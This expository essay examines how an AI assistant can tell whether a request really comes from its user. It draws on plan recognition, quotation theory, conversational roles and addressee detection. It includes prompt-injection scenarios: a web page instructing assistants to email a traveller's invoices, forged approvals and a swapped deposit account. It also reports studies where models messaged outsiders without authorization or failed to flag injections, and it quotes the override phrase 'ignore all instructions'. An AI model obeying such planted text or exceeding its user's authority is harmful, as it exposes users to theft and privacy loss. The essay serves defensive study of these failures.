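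Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum published a similar idea, inverse planning, in 2009. To study how people infer each other's goals, they asked people to watch animated figures move through simple mazes and judge where the figures were going. They then compared these judgements with the probabilities from their models, and the best models matched people closely. Ramírez and Geffner point out that inverse planning requires the value of every action in every situation for every goal, and a complete record of the person's actions. An assistant has no such record of Dana's week, so Ramírez and Geffner's own method, which allows gaps, is more useful here.

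### Two instructions on a conference page

Suppose the assistant opens the conference's website to book Dana's trip and finds two instructions. One tells visitors to register before booking a hotel and to give the hotel their registration number. The other tells any assistant reading the page to send the traveller's last three invoices to an email address.

The numbers here are invented. The registration number gets Dana a discount, so the cheapest trip costs $1,050 with it and $1,200 without. Sending the invoices takes about $5 worth of effort and doesn't help with the trip. With β at 0.02 per dollar, the formula gives these likelihoods.

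| Requested act | Cheapest trip with the act | Cheapest trip without it | Likelihood if it serves the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register first | $1,050 | $1,200 | 0.95 |
| Send invoices, counting only the effort | $1,055 | $1,050 | 0.48 |
| Send invoices, counting $300 for the loss of privacy | $1,350 | $1,050 | 0.0025 |

The 0.48 is plainly wrong, because it implies that people booking a trip send their invoices to strangers about half the time. The formula penalises an irrelevant act only by the effort it takes, and an assistant can send an email with almost no effort. The third row gives a sensible answer because it includes what Dana would lose.

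A rival goal to the trip is theft, and a thief who wants Dana's invoices would almost certainly ask for them, so the request can be given a likelihood of 1 under that goal. If the prior odds are 49 to 1 that an instruction on the page is there to help travellers, the effort-only figure gives a 96% probability that the invoice request is there to help them too. Counting the loss of privacy lowers that to 11%. So the assistant needs a good idea of what Dana cares about before it can use her plan as evidence, and the harms she would mind most may not be reflected in any price.

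Fitting the plan only doubles the odds that the registration instruction is honest, which is surprisingly little. The instruction has a likelihood of 0.95 if it serves the trip and 0.48 if it serves the thief, because it makes no difference to him beyond $5 of effort. A good fit is therefore moderate evidence of honesty, but a poor fit can be very strong evidence against it, at least when the act would leave Dana worse off.

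Neither calculation shows that Dana made the request. The conference organisers presumably wrote the instruction to register, and Dana has never seen it. The calculations estimate whose purpose the act would serve. Whether she has allowed the assistant to follow the organisers is a separate question, which depends on what her grant covers.

### Several people and several plans

The examples so far compare one request with one goal at a time. A real inbox holds requests from many people pursuing many plans, and some of those people are working together. Multi-agent plan recognition deals with this situation and is the formal problem closest to principal attribution.

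*Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle, 2010) starts with a table of what each agent did at each moment, with one row per moment and one column per agent. The observer also has a library of team plans, which are smaller tables of the same sort. A plan for three agents over three steps, for example, lists nine acts. A plan occurs in the observations if its acts match those in consecutive rows of some set of columns, taken in any order.

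A solution is a set of such matches in which every cell belongs to exactly one plan. Many solutions may exist, so each plan has a value and the observer looks for the solution with the highest total. In the paper's example, four agents act over four steps. In the best explanation, agents 1 and 2 work together for the first step while agent 4 works alone, then all three carry out a three-step plan together. Agent 3 works alone throughout, carrying out the same two-step plan twice. This explains all 16 acts and shows the observer who was working with whom at each step.

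The requirement that each act belong to exactly one plan makes this more than a series of separate judgements. If agent 2's first act goes to one team, no other team can use it, and its partners may then need a different explanation for their own acts. This makes the problem hard. Banerjee and colleagues proved that with a single agent and a fully written-out library, a computer can solve it in time that grows only as a polynomial of the size of the input. With several agents it is NP-complete, even if every plan in the library is for a team of three. (Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem.)

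*Branch and Price for Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee and Kraemer, 2011) improves on an earlier algorithm that builds an explanation one plan at a time and abandons it once even the best possible completion would be worth less than a solution already found. The new method generates possible matches as the search needs them instead of listing them all in advance. It did better on block-stacking and computer intrusion detection problems.

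*Multi-Agent Plan Recognition as Planning (MAPRAP)* (2016) describes a program that uses a planner to recognise the plans of teams. In tests with blocks, when the program discarded unpromising explanations aggressively, it constructed an average of 1.05 plans per goal at each time step for teams, compared with 0.56 for single agents. That is a modest increase, given how many more explanations are possible for teams. A week of Dana's mail probably contains so few requests that the worst-case difficulty wouldn't matter much there either.

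Unlike in Dana's case, the columns in Banerjee and colleagues' table already show who did what, so the observer infers only the teams and their plans. In an assistant's table, the columns would be accounts or roles. These don't establish who wrote a request, so the assistant has to infer the author along with the plan.

Suppose the assistant reads a shared task list and finds two unsigned requests, one to archive all mail from Dana's bank unread and one to pay an invoice to a new account. In a given week, there is a 2% chance that a thief has access to the list. A thief always requests a payment, and 40% of the time also asks to hide the bank's mail so that Dana won't see the alert. Dana asks for the bank's mail to be archived in 2% of weeks and for a payment like this in 10%, independently. The assistant can then calculate how likely each way of assigning the two requests to Dana or a thief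 is.

| Who asked to archive the mail | Who asked for the payment | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Dana | 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.00196 | 21% |
| Thief | Thief | 0.02 × 0.40 × 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.00706 | 76% |
| Dana | Thief | 0.02 × 0.60 × 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.00022 | 2% |
| Thief | Dana | 0 | 0% |

(The 0.98 and 0.90 in the second row are the chances that Dana makes neither request herself.)

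If the payment request had appeared alone, there would have been a 90% chance that it was Dana's. The archiving request alone would certainly have been hers, because this thief never asks for only that. Together, they are probably both the thief's, because one plan explains them, while Dana would have to have made two unrelated and fairly unusual requests in the same week. An assistant that judged each request separately and then forgot it would carry out both.

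The formal model also leaves out some things that matter for attribution. It requires each act to belong to exactly one plan, but when Dana registers for the conference, she serves both her own plan to attend and the organisers' plan to sell tickets. It also defines a team as a group of agents carrying out a joint plan, with nobody in charge, so it could correctly put Dana, Lee and Priya in one team working to get an invoice paid without showing that only Omar can approve the new account.

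### Checking each action against the task

Current assistants can use a person's plan to understand an instruction when they know who gave it. In *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a person who has been putting books into a box asks a robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" The robot can work out that the person probably means a book. The researchers trained small models to infer the task the person wanted help with before choosing any actions, and some versions also inferred the person's wider plan.

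On HandMeThat, a test of ambiguous requests in a simulated household, models that inferred the person's intentions as a separate step succeeded 64.5% of the time on average. They outperformed both models that went straight from instruction to action and GPT-4 prompted to follow the same steps. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so that comparison is weak evidence about today's assistants. The benefit of inferring intentions separately seems more likely to last, although the test included no requests from impostors.

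Before an assistant acts, a task-alignment check uses the same inference to test whether the proposed action fits what the user asked for, and stops the action if it doesn't. The check doesn't need to identify who wrote the instruction that led to the action, which makes it attractive when the author is impossible to establish, as with most web pages.

If an action "fits" a plan whenever the two are compatible, then sending somebody three invoices fits a plan to book a trip to Lisbon. The cost comparison of Ramírez and Geffner suggests the stricter test of whether the trip would become more expensive or more difficult if the assistant left the action out. It would cost Dana $150 if the assistant left out the registration, and nothing if it left out the invoices.

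The stricter question can also rule out useful help. If Dana's conference page asks about dietary requirements, the assistant could skip that field and still book the trip, but she might have nothing she can eat at lunch. The clerk who offered to fetch the steaks was useful because he responded to a goal that the customer hadn't stated. A check that recognises only stated goals would prevent some thefts, but it would also prevent much of the help that Cohen and colleagues wanted from a machine.

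### Changed minds and well-chosen lies

People change their plans. Suppose the assistant has booked a trip to Lisbon for Dana, and a message arrives from an unknown address: "Cancel Lisbon and book Porto instead." Someone who still wanted to go to Lisbon would hardly ever write this, say 0.1% of the time. If an impostor would write it 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, which is fairly strong evidence that Dana didn't send it.

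But suppose Dana changes her destination on 5% of her trips and, when she does, sends a message like this 80% of the time. The probability that she would send it is then about 4.1%, and the likelihood ratio is 4.1 in her favour. This calculation differs from the first only in letting her goal change. A plan the assistant inferred on Monday is a poor test of whether a request on Thursday came from her, and when people send a message to change their plans, they often badly need the assistant to follow it.

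An impostor who knows the plan can exploit it. Suppose the hotel requires a deposit by bank transfer, and a thief has replaced the account number on the booking page with his own. Dana can't stay there without paying a deposit, so the request to pay one has a likelihood close to 1 whether the hotel or the thief wrote it. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the assistant can't use the plan to tell which of them it would be paying. A task-alignment check would allow the payment for the same reason.

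Lisý, Píbil and colleagues, in *Game-theoretic Approach to Adversarial Plan Recognition* (2012), criticise earlier work on hostile agents for treating missing evidence as missing by accident. In their view, the adversary chooses a plan knowing that somebody is watching, so the observer should treat recognition as a game. In their example, the adversary has three plans, worth 9, 9 and 7 to it. The observations alone make these plans 20%, 30% and 50% probable, so an ordinary recogniser picks the third. But a rational adversary would never choose the third plan, because the other two are worth more, so the observer should pick the second, which is the more probable of those two.

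In their full model, a plan is also worth less to the adversary when the observer spots its steps. A plan worth 9 is worth 3 if the observer correctly identifies two of them. The adversary therefore looks for a plan that is valuable and hard to spot. In Dana's inbox, a thief would have reason to prefer the false deposit to the request for invoices, so her plan, like her sign-off, becomes weaker evidence of who made the request as thieves adapt.

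In the game's solution, the observer should also vary what it watches at random if an adversary could exploit the gaps in a fixed routine. Similarly, an assistant could sometimes confirm a payment with Dana even when it fits her plan, so that a thief who has studied her trip can't count on the false deposit going through. But Lisý and colleagues assume that both players know the rules of the game, including what each plan is worth and how likely the observer is to notice each step. An assistant would have to guess at most of these, and a thief who has read Dana's mail may know her plans better than the assistant does.

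## How do people tell a quoted instruction from a real one?

Lee's message contains an order, "Yes, pay it to the new account", but Lee is only telling the assistant that Dana gave it. People routinely make this distinction without much trouble. Someone who hears "He said 'shut the door'" doesn't get up to shut it, even though "shut the door" would be a request on its own.

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) explains the difference with the name Jim. Someone who says that Jim went to Paris uses the name to talk about a man, while someone who says that "Jim" has three letters mentions it to talk about a word. Similarly, a person can use "shut the door" to get a door shut, or mention it to report what somebody said.

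Quotation marks are the usual sign of mention, but an unreliable one. Speech has no obvious equivalent, and writers sometimes use italics or indentation instead. An assistant that took everything inside quotation marks as mention and everything outside them as use would make mistakes in both directions. If Dana asks it to "tidy up" her inbox, she is using the quoted words herself, and if she pastes in an article, the words are someone else's but have no quotation marks around them.

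On one old view, quoted words lose their meaning altogether. Quine compared a name inside quotation marks to the "cat" inside "cattle". Treating quoted orders as meaningless would keep them from doing harm, but it would also keep an assistant reading mail from finding out what Lee says Dana wanted. Davidson (1979), in *Quotation*, objected that the view leaves no connection between a quotation and the words it quotes, except that they happen to be spelled the same.

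Davidson's theory is that quotation marks work like a pointing finger. When an angler says "I caught a fish this big" and holds out his hands, his hands show the size but aren't part of the sentence. On this theory, "He said 'shut the door'" is a statement that points at an order, so a hearer can understand the order without having been given it.

A writer can also quote words and use them at the same time. Davidson noticed this in his own sentence "Quine says that quotation 'has a certain anomalous feature'". The quoted words are Quine's, but Davidson's sentence would be incomplete without them. Lee could likewise write that Dana wants the invoice paid "to the new account". Such a report can mislead even when the quotation is accurate. If Dana wrote "Don't pay it to the new account", Lee has quoted four of her words correctly but reported the opposite of what she decided.

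### Direct and indirect speech

Cappelen and Lepore, in *Varieties of Quotation*, describe three ways to report Alice's remark that life is difficult to understand. Direct quotation repeats her words inside quotation marks. In indirect quotation, the reporter says that Alice said life is difficult to understand, which could be true even if she used none of the reporter's words. The third way mixes the two, as Davidson's sentence about Quine does.

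The difference matters when the assistant looks for Dana's approval in her sent mail. If Lee writes that Dana agreed to the payment, Dana may have written only "fine by me", and a search for Lee's wording would miss it. A direct quotation gives the assistant an exact phrase to search for. But direct quotations aren't necessarily verbatim, as Blackwell and colleagues (2015) point out, so a failed search for the exact phrase doesn't show that Lee made it up.

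Direct and indirect speech also treat words such as "I", "you" and "now" differently. These words refer to different things depending on who says them, to whom and when. Suppose Dana tells Lee on Monday, "I will pay you now", and Lee reports this to the assistant on Thursday.

| Word | Dana said, "I will pay you now." | Dana said I will pay you now. |
|---|---|---|
| I | Dana | Lee |
| you | Lee | The assistant |
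| now | Monday | Thursday |

Direct speech keeps the standpoint of the person quoted, while indirect speech takes the reporter's, so Lee has to change Dana's words to keep her meaning, as in "Dana said that she would pay me straight away." *Uttering sentences made up of words and gestures* (De Brabanter, 2007) makes the same point about a man called Keith. If the reporter drops the quotation marks around Keith's opinion, "I" refers to the reporter instead of Keith.

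Losing the quotation marks can change who gets paid. When Lee writes "Dana says pay it to my new account", "my new account" means Lee's if he is paraphrasing Dana and Dana's if he is quoting her. A careless summary of a long email thread would be enough to cause this mistake, even if nobody forged anything.

But these words can also help an assistant find where one person's text stops and another's begins. OpenAI wants its models to work this out when the text is unmarked. If Dana pastes in a paragraph that says "I have been a self-employed plumber since 2009," she probably didn't write it.

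### Who stands behind the words

In "Footing", an essay in *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguishes the animator, who physically produces the words, from the author, who chose them, and the principal, who is committed to what they say. In ordinary conversation one person is usually all three, but a clerk who reads a deposition aloud is only the animator. When an interpreter translates a politician's speech, the politician is the principal, though a speechwriter may have written it.

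The first two roles roughly match the sender and the author of a message to an assistant. The term "principal" is misleading here, because Goffman uses it for anyone whose position the words state, whereas an assistant's principal is someone it acts for. When Lee writes "I need the money today", he is the principal in Goffman's sense, but that doesn't make him a principal of Dana's assistant.

*Participation* (Goodwin, 2004) lists a fourth role from Goffman's work, the figure, which is a character in somebody's talk. *Interactive Footing* (2007) applies Goffman's roles to a story in which a woman called Ann quotes her husband, Don. Both are in some sense speakers of the quoted words, because Don composed them and Ann voices them. Ann also takes a stance towards what Don did by saying them.

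For the sentence that Lee attributes to Dana, the roles depend on whether the message is honest.

| Role | If Lee quotes Dana accurately | If a thief invented the quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers the words | Lee | The thief, through Lee's account |
| Chose the words | Dana | The thief |
| Is committed to them | Dana | Nobody |
| Appears as a figure | Dana | Dana |

An assistant can fill in only the last row from the text of the message. In a forged approval, Dana is a character in the thief's story, so she has not committed herself to the payment.

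Goffman also observes that the authority of someone's words depends on the capacity in which they speak, and that people in committee meetings "change hats" while remaining the same animator and author. Omar might tell Dana over lunch that the new account looks fine to him, but even a word-for-word report of that remark might not amount to his approval as finance director.

Levinson (1988), in *Putting linguistics on a proper footing*, extended Goffman's scheme and suggested basing such roles on a comparison of recurring speech activities across languages. Carrying someone else's message seems a natural activity to compare, because the carrier's job is to deliver words without being their source.

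### Quoting as a performance

Clark and Gerrig proposed in 1990 that quoting someone is a way of demonstrating, which De Brabanter explains as illustrating something by giving an example of it. He describes a customer in a fashion shop who wanted to ask about a grumpy member of staff. The customer said "I didn't see the", pulled a grumpy face in place of an adjective, and finished with "woman today". Someone who quotes similarly performs a sample of another person's words.

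A demonstration shows only some features of the original, and the audience has to work out which. If a speaker quotes Keith as calling something "a pile of roobish", the speaker may want to show Keith's opinion, his northern English accent or his bad manners. The exact wording may not be what the speaker wants to show, which helps explain why direct quotations need not be verbatim.

In *Open Quotation*, Recanati (2001) argues that philosophers have concentrated on what he calls closed quotation and neglected what he calls open quotation. In closed quotation, the quoted words serve as a noun that names a piece of language, as in Keith said "I think that's rubbish". In open quotation, they don't serve as a noun. In De Brabanter's example, "Gerald said he would 'consider running for the Presidency'", the quoted words play their normal role in the sentence while the speaker also puts them on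 display. Recanati thinks open quotation has more to do with what people do with words than with what the words mean.

An assistant may understand every word of a quotation and still not know why the person is quoting it. Goffman gives the example of someone who is tired of hearing "shut the window" and repeats it in a strident voice to mock the person who keeps saying it. Nobody in the room would take the repetition as a request, but in a written transcript it would look the same as the original.

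Goffman also points out that a person asked exactly what somebody said can answer "Shut the window". The answer has no quotation marks and no "she said", so only the preceding question shows that it is a quotation.

### When a reported instruction binds

Sometimes a person who reports an instruction is also passing it on. If a girl runs into the garden and tells her brother, "Mum says come in now," he ought to go in, even though she is only reporting what their mother said.

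Grammar doesn't settle whether a reported instruction is also a real one. As Goffman notes, "I said shut the window" can mean almost exactly what "Shut the window" means if the speaker is repeating a command. In a story about something that happened years ago, the same sentence asks for nothing. A similar ambiguity arose in Perrault and Allen's program, which found three readings of "John asked me to ask you to leave".

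The situation has to settle it. Everyday practice suggests four conditions for a reported instruction to bind the person who hears it:

- the reporter is relaying the words as an instruction, or endorsing them, rather than telling a story or making fun of somebody;
- the original speaker has the authority to have the hearer do this;
- the original speaker meant the instruction to reach the hearer;
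- the report is faithful, which means that the speaker said it, meant what the report conveys, and hasn't since withdrawn it.

The boy can stay in the garden if his sister is imitating their mother, if she is quoting the mother next door, if their mother was calling the dog, or if his sister made it up because she wants the swing.

Someone can relay an order without having any authority of their own. A four-year-old, for example, can deliver an order from Mum to a teenager. So an assistant can't dismiss Lee's message just because Lee isn't one of its principals.

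Someone who relays an instruction may also endorse it, which gives the listener a separate reason to comply if the speaker also has some authority. Suppose a boy's father tells him "Mum says come in now", but has misheard her. The boy should probably still go in, because his father evidently wants him indoors and is entitled to say so. If his sister had misheard instead, he would have no reason to go.

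### The conditions applied to Lee's quotation

Lee is clearly relaying Dana's words as an instruction, since he gives them as the reason to pay. He presumably endorses them too, but his endorsement is no further reason to pay, because he can't direct Dana's assistant and would receive the money himself.

The condition about authority fails even if Lee is honest, because the new account needs Omar's approval. A perfect recording of Dana saying the words would not change this.

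It is less obvious whether Dana meant her order to reach the assistant, though her wording offers some clues. People say "pay it" to somebody who can pay, and Lee can't pay his own invoice. If Dana had been writing only to him, "I'll have it paid" would have been more natural. She may have written to Omar and copied Lee in. Omar may then already be dealing with the invoice, and if the assistant also acted on the order, Lee could be paid twice.

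Lee's message alone gave a 75% chance that Dana approved the payment. Suppose that, if she did, there is an 80% chance she meant the approval for the assistant and not for someone else. The chance that she approved the payment and wanted the assistant to make it is then 0.75 × 0.80, or 60%. These numbers are invented, but every condition that remains in doubt lowers the chance that the instruction is binding.

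Even an accurate quotation can misrepresent what Dana approved. Her "Yes" answers a question that Lee has left out, and only that question would show which invoice "it" was. Dana might also have written "Yes, pay it to the new account once Omar has checked it", in which case Lee quoted her words correctly but left out the condition. So the assistant should look in her sent mail for the whole exchange, including the question and anything she wrote afterwards.

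### "See below, please handle"

Now suppose Dana forwards Lee's message to the assistant herself and writes "see below, please handle" at the top. Those four words are her own request, and everything underneath is text she is showing the assistant.

Dana is clearly endorsing something, but it is hard to say what. If "handle" means "pay", she has made Lee's request her own, and it hardly matters whether the approval he quoted was real. If it means "find out what this is about", she hasn't adopted any of Lee's request. The assistant has to work out which she meant from her habits and what she usually forwards. She can authorize a reply to Lee or an inquiry into the invoice, but a payment to the new account still needs Omar's approval.

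Dana certainly meant the line at the top for the assistant, but Lee was writing to Dana, so "you" in his message means her. If he asks "Can you confirm that you're happy with this?", he wants Dana's consent. An assistant that thought "you" meant itself and answered yes would be consenting in her name.

Forwarded text is usually faithful because the mail program copies it, although anyone can edit the copy before sending it on. But a faithful copy only shows what Lee wrote, and Lee was quoting Dana, so the assistant is reading Lee's quotation of Dana in a message that Dana forwarded. Goffman's example of this nesting is a speaker who thinks he once said that he had lived a certain sort of life. Each layer can be wrong separately. The forwarding is some evidence that Dana did give the approval, since she would probably have objected if she hadn't. But she might have forwarded the message without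 reading to the end, like the user in OpenAI's example who pasted in an article without noticing its last line.

The sender of a covering note may also be a colleague with the authority to make only some of the requests in the thread. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested this with 100 invented email threads, none of which involved an attacker. In each one, a colleague forwarded a message from outside the organisation and made two requests. The colleague was allowed to make the first, such as creating a ticket. The second, which the assistant's principal had not approved, was to send something to the outside contact, such as confirmation of a commitment to a supplier.

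The models nearly always did the permitted task. GPT-5.2 also wrote to the outsider in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the principal had said explicitly that outside communication needed sign-off, GPT-5.2 still did so in 12%, and the other two models stopped entirely. The covering note was a real request from a real colleague, and the mistake was to let its authority spread to everything in the thread. ("Please handle" makes this mistake easy, because it doesn't separate the requests.)

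### Do language models confuse mention with use?

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng et al., 2024) studies replies that repeat hateful or false claims to reject them. For example, a post might call a vaccine "an experimental gene therapy", and a reply might say that this is inaccurate. Across 1,826 such pairs, the longest run of words shared by a post and its reply averaged 3.44 words. The researchers asked models whether each text used the harmful language or mentioned it.

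| Model | Material | Mentions taken for use | Uses taken for mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Hate speech | 20% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | Misinformation | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Hate speech | 7% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Misinformation | 8% | 50% |

GPT-4 made fewer mistakes overall than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the two models tended to make different kinds of mistakes, which an average error rate doesn't show. Most of GPT-4's mistakes were to take mention for use, while GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to take use for mention. An assistant with GPT-4's tendency would wrongly carry out orders that somebody had only quoted. One with GPT-3.5 Turbo's tendency would wrongly refuse real requests because it treated them as talk about requests.

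The confusion seems to have carried over into moderation. GPT-4 labelled replies harmful 4.5% of the time when it had correctly recognised that they mentioned harmful language, and 15.8% of the time when it had got this wrong. Some replies may be harder to read, which would produce both mistakes without one causing the other. But prompts that taught the models the distinction also reduced the errors, so the confusion was probably at least part of the cause.

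The rates are weak evidence about current models, and the test concerned claims, not orders. Gligorić and colleagues also point out that people writing informally often leave out the marks that would show a mention. That problem seems likely to last, and most of Dana's mail is informal.

### Separating instructions from data

Security researchers usually draw a different distinction, between instructions, which a model should follow, and data, which it should only process. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, a 2025 paper by Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, studies this distinction. It is close to the one between use and mention, since the model should understand data without obeying it.

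In their 2026 paper, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that this line is in the wrong place for many attacks. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The statement about the approval is a claim that may be true or false, not an instruction, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions wouldn't catch it. As with Lee's message, an assistant that ignored everything in the email would also ignore a real approval.

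One test of existing defences used 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. In one pair, the first version claimed that company rules had "pre-authorized" the assistant to send acknowledgements, and the second said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two programs for detecting prompt injection, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was somewhat unfair, because Prompt Guard's makers trained it to spot phrases such as "ignore all instructions", and neither version contained any. But it does show that such a filter would be little use against a false claim of approval.

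The researchers then gave the emails to two language models that could send replies: LLaMA-3.3-70B, an ordinary open model, and SecAlign-70B, a version of it with extra training to resist prompt injection. In one condition the user asked only for a summary, so the right behavior was to send no reply.

| Model | Replied when the email claimed authority | Replied when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 54.0% | 49.8% |
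| SecAlign-70B | 88.2% | 85.1% |

The claim of authority made surprisingly little difference. Both models often replied without it, so their main failure was going beyond what the user had asked for rather than believing a false report. The stakes were also low, since a needless acknowledgement rarely hurts anyone, and the models might have been more careful with a payment. Strikingly, though, the model with the security training did worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that this training may have taught it to resist the typical wording of an attack, or may have been designed for a simpler situation in which no outside text should ever lead to an action.

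In other tests by the same researchers, models accepted a made-up quotation from the user as the user's own words. So in the table for a thief's message, the row the model gets wrong is the second, where the thief chose the words.

An assistant can also handle a suspicious message correctly but fail to tell the user about it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave LLaMA and SecAlign about 4,300 emails containing human-written injections, and asked for a summary and a warning about anything suspicious. Neither model sent any of the emails the attackers wanted, but LLaMA flagged 89.8% of the injections to the user and SecAlign flagged only 54.6%. Dana would want to know that somebody was inventing approvals in her name, even if the assistant had refused to pay.

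## How is the requester identified when several people are talking?

Suppose Dana starts a group chat about an invoice with Lee, Omar and her AI assistant. Lee writes, "Shall I send a corrected invoice?" The assistant writes, "Shall I pay this to the new account?" Then Omar writes, "Yes, go ahead." Omar can approve the new account, and he wrote the message himself from his own login. But if he was answering Lee, he hasn't approved the payment.

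In a two-person conversation, it is obvious whom each remark is for and who will speak next, as Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*. In a larger group, a remark may be for one person, several people or everybody, so an assistant has to work out who is speaking, to whom, and which earlier message they are answering.

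### Addressees, side participants and overhearers

Goffman divided the speaker into several roles, and Clark and Carlson similarly divided hearers in *Hearers and Speech Acts* (1982). The addressee is the person the speaker is asking or telling something. Side participants belong to the conversation but aren't being spoken to at that moment. Overhearers listen without taking part. Speakers make sure side participants can follow what they say to the addressee, but they aren't obliged to do the same for overhearers.

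An assistant could be in any of these positions when it reads the same five words from Dana.

| Dana writes "Please pay Lee on Friday" | The assistant is | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| To the assistant | The addressee | Treat it as a request |
| To Omar, in the group chat | A side participant | Remember what Dana wants, but leave the payment to Omar |
| To Omar, in an old thread that the assistant finds | An overhearer | Treat it as a clue to what Dana wanted then, which may lack context |

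An assistant should sometimes act on a remark addressed to someone else because, as Clark and Carlson noticed, a speaker can ask one person to do something while talking to another. If Dana tells Omar, "My assistant will send you the invoice by noon", she is talking to Omar but also asking the assistant to send the invoice. *On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue* (2026) proposes treating address as a matter of degree instead of giving each hearer a fixed label, which seems to fit cases like this better.

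*Issues in Multiparty Dialogues* (Traum, 2004) lists the problems that a dialogue system faces when it has more than one user. Some concern roles, such as who is speaking, whom they are addressing and what each person's job is. Others concern managing the conversation, such as whose turn it is, which channel to use, how to keep several threads apart, who has the initiative and who is paying attention. The rest concern what the participants have agreed and their obligations to each other. Between two people, a question obliges the listener to answer, and "okay" shows that the listener has understood. In a group, it may be unclear who has to answer, or whether one person's "okay" applies to the others. If the assistant writes "I'll pay this today unless anyone objects" and only Lee replies, it can't conclude that Omar agrees.

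### How the three tasks help each other

Identifying the speaker, the addressee and the message replied to are separate tasks, but an answer to one helps with the others. Suppose 60% of replies like Omar's answer the latest question, which in this case was the assistant's. If he had written "Yes, send it", and people are six times as likely to say that about an invoice as about a payment, the probability that he was answering the assistant would fall to 20%. The assistant would then also know that his addressee was probably Lee. (These numbers are invented.)

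Ouchi and Tsuboi (2016), in *Addressee and Response Selection for Multi-Party Conversation*, built a system that had to choose both whom to address and what to say. They saw the main difficulty as modelling who was talking about what at the same time. *MPC-BERT* (2021) took this further with a single model of who says what to whom, trained partly by finding the message that another message answered and finding messages by the same speaker. The model beat earlier methods at identifying addressees, identifying speakers and choosing responses, which suggests that these three tasks share useful information.

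General-purpose language models weren't immediately good at recognizing who is being addressed. *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* (2025) reports that GPT-4o struggled to do this in three-person Japanese conversations. It correctly identified the addressee of an explicit question, but in other examples it answered that the speaker was addressing nobody in particular when they were addressing one person.

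More recent results are better but still far from reliable. Fukuda and colleagues tested how well models could identify whom a speaker was addressing in recordings of ten four-person meetings. Always guessing the whole group was right 47.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given video, sound and a transcript, scored 55.7%, and a much simpler classifier trained for the task scored 56.4%. On parts of two meetings, human judges scored 66.6% and Gemini 61.4%. The judges weren't native English speakers, so other people might do better, but the task is evidently hard for humans too.

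When Fukuda and colleagues removed the earlier conversation, Gemini's accuracy on those two meetings fell from 61.4% to 38.3%. An assistant added to a chat partway through should therefore read the earlier messages before deciding whether a new one is addressed to it.

Knowing how the participants are related also helps. Jin, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn*, tested this on dialogue from Chinese television dramas. GPT-5 mini identified the exact set of addressees 73.2% of the time without this information and 79.5% with it. Fine-tuning had a larger effect on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, raising its accuracy from 61.4% to 80.9%. Adding the relationships then raised accuracy by another 6 to 9 percentage points.

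In these dramas, 71% of lines contained no explicit sign of whom they were for. The hardest lines named somebody other than the addressee. For example, if Lee said to Dana, "Omar has to approve this," an assistant might mistake it for a message to Omar. Television scripts may be easier than real conversation, where people interrupt and talk over one another.

An assistant doesn't need to identify everybody's addressee if it can determine when to respond, but models have trouble with that too. Jin and colleagues assigned each model the role of one participant in a conversation and asked whether that person could naturally speak next. On English television dialogues, gpt-oss-120b output "yes" for more than 99% of the people who did speak next and more than 99% of those who didn't. An assistant with this tendency would join in after almost every message.

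### Was that meant for the speaker in the kitchen?

Voice assistants faced these problems before chat assistants did. A smart speaker in a kitchen picks up the television and family conversations as well as requests, so it has to determine which speech is meant for it. It may also need to identify who spoke, for example before reading out someone's calendar. A wake word such as "Alexa" helps with the first problem, but the word can also come from the television, and people prefer not to repeat it before every follow-up request.

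In *Device-directed Utterance Detection*, Mallidi and colleagues at Amazon (2018) built a classifier to tell requests from background speech. Its equal error rate was 5.2%, meaning that when it was set to ignore requests and accept other speech at the same rate, it made each mistake 5.2% of the time. The rate was 20.1% using only the recognised words and 10.9% using only the sound. An assistant in a text chat has no sound to use, but it may have other cues, such as an "@" before its name.

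Even a 5.2% error rate can cause frequent mistakes if most of what the device hears isn't addressed to it. Suppose 20% of the speech it hears while waiting for a follow-up is a request. The device will correctly accept 19.0% of everything it hears and wrongly accept 4.2%, so about 18% of the speech it accepts was meant for somebody else.

Recognising voices can be more accurate. *ECAPA-TDNN* (Desplanques et al., 2020) reported an equal error rate of 0.87% on recordings of celebrities, and 2.12% in a test that compared only people of the same sex and nationality. Two sisters in the same kitchen would probably be even harder to tell apart. These results are several years old, and current products may do better.

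A device that made neither mistake would still have to judge authority, for example whether a child who asks it to order sweets is allowed to spend the family's money.

### Muses-Bench: several people with different authority

An assistant shared by an office has a similar problem, because several colleagues may be entitled to direct it and may want different things. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models in this situation with a benchmark called Muses-Bench. The model interfaces they used had no separate roles for different users, so the researchers put everyone's words into a single user message and labelled each part with the speaker's name.

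The benchmark has three scenarios:

- **Instruction following:** several people with stated levels of authority give instructions, and the model has to choose which to follow and then carry them out.
- **Access control:** the model guards something confidential, such as salary data, and should share it only with authorised people. Some of the others pretend to have permission or put pressure on the model.
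- **Meeting coordination:** the model has to find a time that suits all the required participants, who may not mention all their constraints at first.

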